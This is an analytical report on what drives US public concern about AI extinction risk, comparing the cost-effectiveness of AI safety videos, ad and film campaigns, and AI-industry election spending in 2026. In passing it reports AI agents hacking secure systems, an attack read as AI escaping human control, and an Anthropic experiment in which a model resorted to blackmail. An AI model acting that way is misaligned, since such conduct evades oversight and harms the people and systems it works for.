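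Both analyses stop in October 2024. Most of the rise in awareness came afterwards, so nobody has shown that coverage of existential risk increased at the same time. Coverage very likely increased in the summer of 2026, but measuring by how much would require counting the articles.

### Four explanations compared

Events fit the timing best. General concern jumped soon after ChatGPT appeared, searches about regulation rose after the Raine lawsuit, and awareness of extinction risk was highest after the break-ins. In the October 2026 poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger on the list. This fits with a summer of hacking by AI agents, although the pollsters have no earlier figure for comparison. The break-ins can't explain the whole rise in awareness, because awareness had already risen from 7% to 24% before any of them.

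Almost everyone learned of those events through the media, so the effects of the events and the coverage are as hard to separate as they were for the accident at Three Mile Island. Many alarming results in AI research get little attention and provoke no public reaction, which suggests that coverage has an effect of its own. But after years of heavy coverage, AI is a top issue for only 6% of voters, which is less than agenda-setting theory would predict. Eom and colleagues found that people who paid more attention to news about the politics and ethics of new technologies were more supportive of AI research. As with nanotechnology, some earlier trait may lead people both to follow such news and to like technology.

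Using AI could make people more worried by showing them how capable it has become, or less worried by making it familiar. Tynes, in *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise*, notes that about half of American adults used chatbots in 2026, up from a third two years earlier. Over that period, concern barely changed among people over 30, but it rose among young people, who use chatbots most, along with their fears about jobs. Someone who has watched a chatbot do an entry-level task may reasonably doubt that employers will keep paying people to do it.

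People's own use of AI does not explain fear of extinction well, however. Most people find AI only modestly useful, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes, while the people who build it are the most alarmed. Americans also view AI's effect on themselves more favourably than its effect on society. In October 2026, 49% called it bad for them personally and 57% called it bad for society. Eom and colleagues found a wider gap, with 24% seeing a serious risk to themselves and 49% a serious risk to society. If people were generalising from their own experience, the personal and societal figures should be closer together.

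Campaign advertising alone probably caused little of the change. A 10-point rise among some 260 million American adults would be 26 million people. At the $20 per person in the earlier invented example, changing that many minds would cost about $520 million, before allowing for any fading of the effect. This estimate doesn't apply to the open letters, which reached the public as news. Each letter was at once an event, a burst of coverage and a piece of campaigning, so there may be no clear answer to which of these caused a rise in concern.

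Campaigners may also have affected how people understood later events. A reader who had never heard of AI escaping human control might have taken the Hugging Face attack for an ordinary hack. After three years of warnings, journalists and readers could also interpret it as a case of AI escaping control, much as *The China Syndrome* had prepared audiences for a meltdown. If so, the early letters could have had most of their effect in 2026, and surveys taken just after each letter would have missed it. This is plausible but untested, and campaigners have an interest in believing it.

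Events and the news about them seem the most likely cause of the jump in general concern in 2023 and of a large part of the recent rise in awareness. Young people's fears about jobs may come partly from their own use of AI. How much campaigns contributed is unknown.

### Data that would separate the causes

More frequent surveys would help most. To reliably detect a rise from 34% to 37%, a pollster needs to survey about 3,900 people before an event and 3,900 after it. Nobody knows when the next incident will come, so the survey has to run continuously. At the $1.57 per participant that Noah Wilson paid for his online readers, a monthly survey of 3,900 people would cost about $73,000 a year. Such a survey would have shown whether awareness in 2026 rose before or after July.

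Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whose views changed. If a pollster recorded each person's news sources and chatbot use before an incident, it could compare regular news readers with people who avoid the news, and heavy chatbot users with people who have never tried one. These comparisons would not be randomised, but they would rule out the possibility that the groups differed only because worried people started reading more about AI afterwards.

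Researchers could separate the effect of news coverage on public awareness from the effect of the events themselves by studying incidents that companies disclosed on busy news days. If a serious incident got little attention because of an election or a war, they could see how it affected awareness with less coverage. They would first have to extend the content analyses beyond 2024 and count stories by week.

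Researchers can isolate the effects of personal use and of campaigns more easily because they can randomise both. They could give free chatbot subscriptions to a random half of a group of non-users and survey the whole group six months later. Campaigners could randomise their advertising by media market, as the CDC did. National news reaches every market, so it would not distort the comparison.

Very little research of this kind exists. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% were surveys, 12.4% were survey experiments and 3.2% analysed news coverage. The studies included almost no questions about artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI that most extinction warnings are about.

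## AI safety videos and what a minute of viewing costs

Few campaigners publish both what they spent and what they achieved, though the makers of online videos about AI risk are a partial exception. YouTube shows how many views each video has, and several channels have disclosed their costs and viewing times. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, September 2025) uses these figures to estimate what a dollar spent on such videos buys.

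Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, and Abramovitch distributes some of its money. Manifund had already funded AI safety videos and was considering funding more, so both had reason to hope for good results.

### The formula and its weights

A viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person. Abramovitch and Chen multiply viewer-minutes by three weights:

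*quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment*

They then divide the result by the cost, including the value of the creators' time. They assume that the average viewer watched 33% of a video if its creator did not supply viewing data.

| Weight | What it measures | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Audience quality | How much a viewer matters, compared with a random person anywhere in the world | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
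| Fidelity | How well a minute gets the message across, compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video | 0.01 to 10 |
| Alignment | How close the message is to the one the funder most wants to spread | −1 to 1 |

Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. A video watched only by the president of the United States might score a billion on the audience scale. A funder who mainly wants people to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video about a pause 0.5 on the alignment scale.

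### Three channels worked through

Abramovitch and Chen credited Miles with 31.6 million viewer-minutes and guessed that his work had cost $1 million in total, or $100,000 a year. That is about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. They scored his audience at 12 and his fidelity and alignment at 1 each. Multiplying by these scores gives about 380 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

Miles replied that people had watched his own channel for 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel. He thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. His figures give about 480 viewer-minutes per dollar, or 5,750 after adjustment, 15 times the original result. Chen defended the higher cost, arguing that Miles had funded some of the work himself and could have earned a salary elsewhere. Miles's figures also leave out whatever Computerphile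 spent on its videos.

Rational Animations, which makes animated films, has the most views of the channels compared but ranked eighth. Abramovitch first estimated its budget at about $3.5 million from public grant records, and the channel then gave him the true figure of $4,395,132. He says this is more than all the other channels spent together.

The cheapest viewing per minute came from the first long video on AI in Context, a channel run by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The video dramatised "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies lose control of advanced AI. An earlier figure for its cost was about $126,000, including $75,000 of staff time. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, Messinger (2025) put the cost at about $160,000 and reported 1.4 million hours of viewing. That is 84 million minutes, or 525 minutes per dollar before any adjustment.

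Abramovitch and Chen conclude that good channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 hours. Two of the best, Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, earn money from advertising and sponsors, and Abramovitch and Chen subtract this revenue from each channel's costs. Subtracting $500,000 of revenue reduces Cognitive Revolution's costs from $750,000 to $250,000, which triples its quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. This makes sense for a donor who only has to cover the difference, but the podcast still costs $750,000 to make.

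### Compared with buying attention

Abramovitch and Chen compare these channels with three ways of buying people's attention directly.

| Method | Calculation | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Paying people the average global wage to watch | 60 minutes ÷ $6 | 10 |
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | 0.25 minutes ÷ $0.03 | 8.3 |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | 120 million viewers × 0.5 minutes ÷ $8 million | 7.5 |

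The arithmetic is right, but it compares raw minutes from advertising with 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar from good channels. Cognitive Revolution's three quality weights multiply to about 2.4. If that is typical, good channels produce about 63 to 125 raw minutes per dollar, roughly 8 to 15 times as many as advertising.

Abramovitch and Chen multiply the Super Bowl figure by 3 because most viewers are American. But Abramovitch has said that a scale based on income would give the average American a 7. With a weight of 7, the Super Bowl advertisement produces about 53 adjusted minutes per dollar, and good channels produce only about 3 to 6 times as many.

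The estimate for paying people to watch is too generous if the campaign needs Americans, because a dollar buys only about 2 minutes at the rate Noah Wilson paid his American readers. The costs of the two kinds of advertising also exclude production, whereas the channels' costs include it. Online videos therefore seem to be a cheap way to get people's attention, though their cost advantage is probably smaller than in the headline figures.

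### Disputes over data and taste

Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts, documentaries and TikTok clips about AI, gave the most detailed criticism. Abramovitch and Chen had listed a score of 18 for his TikTok clips, but he calculated 389. He said they had underestimated his viewing time about tenfold and counted $24,000 of work when he had done only $8,000 worth under his grant. Abramovitch replied that the cost should be $26,000, because Trazzi had posted for 13 weeks and unpaid time is still a cost. He argued that creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves.

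Trazzi accepted the $26,000 figure and supplied a corrected total of 4.15 million minutes, which gives 160 raw minutes per dollar. He still disagreed with Abramovitch and Chen about quality. Their combined weight of 0.1 gives the clips a score of 16, while his weight of 1 gives 160. He had first chosen a weight of 2, then halved it when he realised that his fidelity scale was more generous than theirs.

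Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge that the weights are personal judgements and invite readers to enter their own. Chen says they are more confident in the ranking of the channels than in what a quality-adjusted minute is worth. But a tenfold disagreement about one weight can move a channel from near the bottom of the ranking to the top group.

Advertising prices offer a rough check on how to value short clips against long videos. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, says a view of a short clip earns a tenth to a hundredth as much as a view of a long video. But a 15-second view is a fortieth as long as a ten-minute one, so advertisers may value a minute of each about equally. That would be a reason not to discount short clips much beyond the difference in length.

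Trazzi also objected to the assumption that people watch 33% of a podcast. Viewers of his most popular podcasts watched 12% on average, so the assumption could overstate podcast viewing nearly threefold. The 33% figure looks about right for scripted videos, since viewers watched 29% and 35% of AI in Context's first two. Trazzi also noticed that the entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast used the views of the Institute's whole channel, about 17 million, when the podcast had about 1 million. Abramovitch agreed that this entry was very uncertain.

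Some podcasts buy views by advertising their episodes. Trazzi argued that if nearly all of a channel's views come from advertisements, its score mostly measures the price of YouTube advertising. Abramovitch replied that the calculation already includes the cost of the advertisements, and that paying to promote a good video can be sensible. His answer holds if people who click on an advertisement watch for as long as those who find the video themselves. If they stop sooner, the calculation would not reflect it, because it assumes that viewers watch a fixed 33% of each video.

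### What the next dollar buys

Abramovitch and Chen measured average results, as they point out, but a funder needs to know what additional money would achieve. The AI in Context team, for example, expected its first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and it got 8.9 million. If it had got 50,000 views with the same average watch time, it would have produced about 3 minutes of viewing per dollar, less than half as many as a Super Bowl advertisement.

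| AI in Context video | Estimated cost | Views | Hours watched | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI 2027 scenario | $160,000 | 8.9 million | 1.4 million | 525 |
| The Grok chatbot's praise of Hitler | $174,000 | 2.7 million | 419,000 | 144 |

The second video was also a success by any normal standard, but it produced less than a third as much viewing per dollar. One of Trazzi's documentaries had a more ordinary result. According to his final report, he spent $13,500 on contractors and got 2,600 hours of viewing, or about 12 minutes per dollar before counting his own time.

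The comparison also leaves out creators who tried and gave up. A funder of new channels will pay for the failures too, so the average for established channels overstates what to expect. But some channels will grow. Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates, complained that judging a channel on its first year misses most of its potential value. Abramovitch declined to count future growth because every creator would predict a lot of it.

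### Minutes, minds and emails

The formula's biggest weakness is that it counts minutes watched, which are several steps away from a change in policy or research. The charity researcher Michael Dickens doubts that each additional minute is worth as much as the last. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first by a wide margin. Abramovitch replied that few people have ever acted because of a one-minute video and that the value of a minute falls only slightly as people watch more. Neither had data on how watching changes behaviour.

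The formula doesn't include accuracy either. A misleading video can score highly if it gets its message across and the funder likes the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that a Species video about an Anthropic experiment did poorly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then got 10 million views. Anthropic's paper did contain a detail that supported the new title, but the example shows how counting minutes rewards the most alarming description that can be defended.

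Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposes multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. His main example is a video by the small animation channel Siliconversations, which urged viewers to email their representatives through a tool built by ControlAI, a British campaign group. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which got 1.4 million views. Trazzi believes, from talking to both organisations, that it led to far fewer emails. He thinks Siliconversations did better because its whole video was about sending the email. His explanation is plausible but only a guess, because the two channels have different audiences.

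Emails influence policy more directly than minutes of viewing do, but each one achieves little. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that over 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers persuaded about 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign its campaign statement. At that rate, the Siliconversations emails would produce one or two signatures. Trazzi warns that counting only immediate actions could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

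AI in Context paid about 1.8 cents per view for its first video, close to what the vaccine campaigns paid per person reached, and its average viewer watched for about nine minutes. Only a randomised test of the video would show what share of viewers it persuaded. If each view were a different person and, to pick an arbitrary figure, 1% of them became more concerned about AI risk, the cost would be $1.80 per person persuaded.

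### What 80,000 Hours knows about its viewers

Messinger and Floyd wrote in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that the channel would tell people about the risks of advanced AI and what they can do about them. Six months later, Messinger reported about 197,000 new subscribers from the first video and 50,000 from the second. But she wrote that 80,000 Hours had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. Her team was also unsure what it wanted viewers to do.

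Messinger considers an hour of video worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Website readers are more likely to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach and are probably more attentive, but video viewers are less likely to have found the organisation without the video. By her estimate, the first video cost 11 cents per hour of viewing. Video viewing worth an hour's reading therefore cost between 33 cents and $33. She says that even the top of this range compares well with other programmes 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile.

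Much of the feedback came from people who already liked the videos. Over 97% of those who rated the first one gave it a like, and the science presenter Hank Green urged his followers to watch the second, though Messinger could see no clear effect on its views. Some YouTube commenters called the first video alarmist or too speculative. A reader of Messinger's retrospective argued that the video left out important caveats, including how far the AI 2027 forecast depends on its authors' own guesses.

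80,000 Hours reported in its early 2026 *Half-year update* that it had doubled its video staff to four. The update credits 181 newly identified job placements to the organisation's job board but gives no placement count for the videos.

### Evidence that videos recruit

Most of the evidence that videos bring people into AI safety work is about Miles. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Mox, a San Francisco workspace connected with Manifund, credits him with dozens of career changes.

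If Miles's work cost $1 million and produced only those three recruits, each cost about $330,000. If it produced 30, each cost $33,000, or $10,000 using Miles's own estimate of his funding. The evidence is people's own explanations of their careers, and some might have entered the field anyway. Abramovitch also met most of the 50 at Mox and a local social event, where people interested in AI safety gather, so his sample can't show how many viewers became recruits. Trazzi pointed out that for about eight years Miles was almost the only person making such videos, so people would name him first whatever his influence.

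Still, several people independently naming one presenter is better evidence than a view count. It suggests that a technical channel can be worth more to the field than one would expect from its modest audience, which is why Abramovitch and Chen weighted Miles's audience so heavily.

### Programmes for creators in 2026

Mox justified its Frame Fellowship for video creators with an estimate of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. The fellowship ran for eight weeks from January to March 2026, with 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants. The organisers' report, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, counts over 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views. About 60% of the fellows later received funding, contracts or partnerships from organisations including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. This support shows that campaigners valued the fellows' work,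 but it doesn't show whether the content changed public opinion.

The report gives neither viewing time nor total cost. If the average view lasted one minute, which is generous for short clips, the programme produced 7 million viewer-minutes. To match 120 minutes per dollar, it must have cost less than $60,000, or about $5,300 per fellow for eight weeks in San Francisco. It probably cost more, although a fair assessment would also count the videos fellows make afterwards. According to the Inquirer, fellows had to devote only 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, so some of the views may have been of videos unrelated to AI.

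A second group of 14 fellows began a ten-week programme on 7 September. *Meet the Fellows* says that several will make videos with AI safety organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the research training programme MATS.

In July 2026, nearly 60 creators attended a month-long bootcamp in Berkeley called Plz Don't Kill Us, partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They had to post a short video every day, but it did not have to be about AI. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* reports that one organiser hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would. Most participants' videos did not go viral, and the organisers had not yet completed a full review. One video about AI got more than 6 million views, nearly as many as the whole Frame programme, but it argued that people exaggerate how much water data centres use. Whether that video helps a campaign about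 extinction depends entirely on the alignment weight.

Other campaigners pay creators who already have an audience. The videos on ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while an episode of Green's programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Sponsors benefit from a creator's audience and reputation, but the creator may not share their views. Green, for example, told reporters that he leaned towards thinking it silly to believe AI would kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 creator projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

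Critics call these programmes astroturfing, meaning paid campaigning that looks like a spontaneous movement. The bootcamp's organisers said they would welcome videos that dismissed existential risk, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the bootcamp's videos and saw none that did. Viewers who learn about the funding may trust the creators less, but nobody has tested by how much.

The AI industry's supporters also pay creators, at much higher rates. An AI safety proposal on Manifund to hire 100 small creators budgeted $55,000 for about 275 videos, or $200 each. Marketing agencies, by contrast, were offering creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video, according to a *WIRED* report reproduced by Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies. The videos were to promote the group Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI threatens Americans.

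## Advertising and film campaigns about AI in 2026

In 2026 several organisations paid to show warnings about AI to people who had not sought them out, unlike online videos, which mostly reach people who choose to click on them. The organisations said a lot about their messages but very little about results. Political groups funded largely by people in the AI industry spent more than $110 million on that year's congressional elections, some of it to elect supporters of AI regulation and some to defeat them.

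### Protect What's Human

The Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human on 9 February 2026 to build support for regulating AI at state and federal level. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced a budget of up to $8 million. The campaign started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each state. Several of those states were considering AI laws.

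Combs's *Protect what's human* describes two of the 60-second advertisements. In one, the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and "first dates that shaped us", and says that machines cannot raise children. The other praises the hands that built America and ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, endorsed the campaign.

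As Combs reports them, neither script mentions extinction, although the Institute had collected signatures for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) only four months earlier. One likely reason is that messages about jobs and children do better in surveys than messages about extinction. Another is the Institute's choice of allies. In March it helped to coordinate a declaration of 34 principles on AI, whose signatories included Steve Bannon, a teachers' union, the actors' union and several faith organisations, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. These allies can all agree that a chatbot should not bring up a child. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that such allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

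The obvious objection is that the Institute cares most about large-scale dangers but argues for regulation on other grounds. Viewers who find out could feel misled, and the laws they support might do nothing about loss of control. In its defence, the Institute's leaders say they also worry about jobs and children, and a one-minute advertisement doesn't have to list every reason for supporting a law. The softer message did not win over critics in Silicon Valley and the White House, who call the Institute's work "doomerism" that would help China.

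About 24 million adults live in the five states. If the Institute spent all $8 million there, it would spend about 33 cents per adult, compared with roughly 20 cents for the 2012 *Tips* campaign against smoking, so the budget is respectable for the area. If persuading one person cost $20, as in the earlier invented example, the campaign would persuade 400,000 people, or 1.7% of those adults, a change too small for an ordinary state poll to detect. The launch announcement included no target for opinion or legislation and no mention of evaluation. The Institute could have learned a lot by randomising its advertising by media market, as the CDC did.

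### Do Not Accept

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did mainly technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to warning about superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). In November 2026 it launched the campaign Do Not Accept with the agency Don't Panic. Its premise is that AI companies have signed the public up to terms nobody agreed to.

The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, lists these terms. One reads "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control", and another says that this "will very likely kill everyone". The site gives evidence for each, including the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause development it could not make safe. It asks visitors to add their name, email address and town. The campaign also has a short film, which MIRI intends to show in cinemas, and outdoor advertising planned for New York, according to rcc (2026)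 in *rcc's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

The site doesn't list a budget. MIRI sought $6 million for all its work in its fundraiser at the end of 2025, so the campaign's budget is probably small compared with the election spending.

rcc thinks the film will convince few people who don't already know the subject. It never defines superintelligence, which some viewers may confuse with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general. It asserts that superintelligence threatens everything we love without explaining why. The emotional scenes remind viewers that human extinction would be bad, which they already believed, and then ask them to oppose something the film has not connected to extinction. Viewers have to visit a website to hear the argument, and most won't.

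Other forum members disagreed. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous machines from *The Terminator*, and that plenty of people respond better when emotion comes before argument. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, since its absence suggests that few people really care.

Both sides could be right about different viewers. In August 2026 about a third of Americans surveyed named AI as a possible cause of extinction without being prompted. The film might remind them of the issue and make it more salient. The other two-thirds include many people who need the missing link. Evidence from other subjects leans towards rcc's view, because advertisements about unfamiliar subjects do best when they tell people something new.

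MIRI could settle much of this cheaply. It could show the film to half of a sample and show the other half a version with one added sentence on why a superintelligence might kill people, then measure both opinions and sign-ups. Its record suggests it may not run such a test. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that it was trying many channels because the effectiveness of articles, podcasts and interviews was hard to measure. The number of signatures on the new site will show how many people responded but not how many changed their minds, because the keenest signers probably agreed beforehand.

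### ControlAI's advertising and its briefings

ControlAI, the British group behind the email tool in the Siliconversations video, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence in two ways. It tries to reach the public through sponsored videos, journalists and its website, and it meets legislators directly. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives these counts:

| Public campaign | Direct work with legislators |
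|---|---|
| "Millions" of people informed | More than 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries since November 2024 |
| "Tens of thousands" helped to contact a representative | More than 125 supporters among British lawmakers and 30 among Canadian ones |

All the figures come from ControlAI, which does not give an advertising budget with them. It says that the British lawmakers support the campaign partly because they received thousands of messages from the public. This is probably true of some, but an earlier estimate was that over 10,000 emails had led to only 5 to 10 signatures, less than a tenth of the 125 total. People have sent more emails since, so the share may have grown. Several of the most prominent supporters also sit in the House of Lords, whose members have no constituents to answer to.

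Most of the signatures therefore seem to have come from meetings, so ControlAI's record is better evidence for lobbying than for advertising. Advertising could still help lobbying if a member of parliament who has received 50 letters is more willing to take a meeting. ControlAI could test this by advertising in randomly chosen constituencies for a month and then requesting meetings in every constituency. It would also help to know what politicians do after signing the statement, since signing commits them to very little.

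### *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* came out on 26 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell while expecting his first child, interviews AI researchers and executives about the world the child will inherit. MIRI (2026) urged its supporters to buy tickets and tell others about the film, hoping to repeat their success in getting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* onto the *New York Times* bestseller list. MIRI thought the film could be as valuable as the book for alerting policymakers and the public, especially if it did well at the box office. Like the nuclear freeze activists in 1983, MIRI could promote a film on its subject for almost nothing.

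The writer of New York Cartoons, who was a guest at a screening, described a "profound existential crisis" and compared the film to *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary on climate change. An invited guest who writes a long post about a film is not a typical viewer. Box-office figures measure how many people paid to see the film, but not what they took away from it.

The comparison with Gore's film is also useful because researchers studied its effects. Jessica Nolan (2010) found that viewers left knowing more about global warming, more concerned about it and more willing to act, but a month later this willingness had not reliably led to action. Grant Jacobsen (2011) found that in the two months after the film's release, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rose by about 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to other areas. There was little sign that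 the new buyers bought again a year later.

Jacobsen's method needs no survey and would suit a study of *The AI Doc*. A researcher with ControlAI's records could count the people who wrote to their representatives before and after the release, and compare places near a cinema that showed the film with places further away. The places would differ to begin with, because cinemas choose films they expect local people to like, but a sudden gap in these numbers in April would be hard to explain without the film.

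### Anthropic's "hard questions"

In July 2026 Anthropic, a company that builds advanced AI, raised the danger of AI in a television commercial during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes it as opening on a burning house. One voice asks whether AI can be trusted. Another asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions", and Anthropic said in its announcement that addressing them was its job. It did not ask viewers to do anything in particular.

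People online mocked the advertisement. One viral post made fun of it for answering the question of how to stop a dangerous superintelligence with half a second of gravestones. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, wrote that he had thought it was satire. Landymore thought Anthropic was trying to look worried so that people would see it as the good guys. These reactions don't show what ordinary football viewers thought, since people who post about an advertisement are a small and opinionated group.

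A warning from a product's maker can be unusually credible, because the maker would seem to profit from keeping quiet, but Anthropic's commercial was also a sales pitch. It could plausibly make viewers think more about the danger but want regulation less, if they conclude that responsible people are already dealing with it. Evaluators would therefore have to measure both concern and support for regulation. If they measured only concern, a rise would seem to help the AI safety movement even if viewers had also become more content to leave the matter to Anthropic.

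### Who should deliver the warning

Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican organiser who campaigns for AI safeguards with his wife Randan, told Shapira in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that even trillions of dollars from large technology companies would probably not move opinion very far, because Americans don't trust the companies. Nobody has tested this hunch. The Steinhausers want Republicans, parents and religious leaders to speak instead. The nanotechnology experiments give this approach some support, since participants tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values.

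Members of the AI safety movement have trouble reaching outsiders. Transformer describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", which makes sense only to people who know that GPUs are the chips used to train AI. Transformer also quotes Aella, who helped start the Berkeley bootcamp for creators, as saying that nerds "don't know how to talk".

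Parents such as Garcia can speak about chatbots and children with an authority that engineers lack, but they have no special knowledge of how an AI system might escape control. AI researchers have that knowledge, but in the AI Impacts polls the argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the risk. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* urges readers to tell their friends, family and colleagues what worries them, because people learn from those they trust which views are sensible.

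The best speaker probably depends on what the campaign is asking for. A mother is a good advocate for a law on chatbots, but a retired general might be a better one for a treaty. Campaigners could test this by having several speakers record the same script, showing each version to a random share of viewers, and reporting the results separately for Republicans and Democrats.

Alarming messages also reach a few people who may react dangerously. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat group of the activist organisation PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. A single case can't show that campaigns cause violence, but it is a reason for campaigns to offer frightened people lawful ways to act.

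### Industry money in the elections

Leading the Future, the largest super PAC on the AI industry's side, started in August 2025. Super PACs are American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. By February 2026, Leading the Future had received $50 million from donors including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). The group wants one national framework for AI, which NOTUS calls the industry's euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

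Its main opponent, Public First, supports stricter rules and received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Much of the money on both sides therefore came from AI companies or their investors. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
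|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI regulation law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The two super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on his race, according to Sledge's analysis of election filings, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested races in the general election. These figures come from a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

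Leading the Future preferred to spend in primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The field experiments on election advertising are consistent with this, since average effects were close to zero in general elections and larger in primaries, although the estimates for primaries were imprecise.

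The totals omit some advertising. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Leading the Future also passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Much of the spending counted in the totals had aims other than persuading the public about AI. Leading the Future supported plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. It was seeking goodwill in Congress and, its critics say, warning other legislators of the consequences of acting as Bores had.

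### What the November results show

In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters thought AI would harm society more than help it. In exit polling reported by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. By contrast, only 6% had named AI as one of their top two issues in *The Argument*'s survey. Much of the difference must come from the questions, because the one behind the 56% figure mentioned AI and grouped it with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills.

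Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio appealed to voters' unease about data centres and defeated Republican incumbents. But Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, including in races where AI hardly came up, so these wins are weak evidence that AI decided any race.

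*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI industry's super PACs made their biggest bet of the general election on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. They spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the report, and she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. The result does not show whether the money helped her. Without it, she might have lost by more, or she might have lost by less because opponents could not have mentioned it.

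The networks' win rates are also weak evidence of their influence. Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%, mainly because Leading the Future tended to back candidates who were going to win anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Public First did help elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. Because they know the subject well, they may matter more than a dozen legislators without that knowledge.

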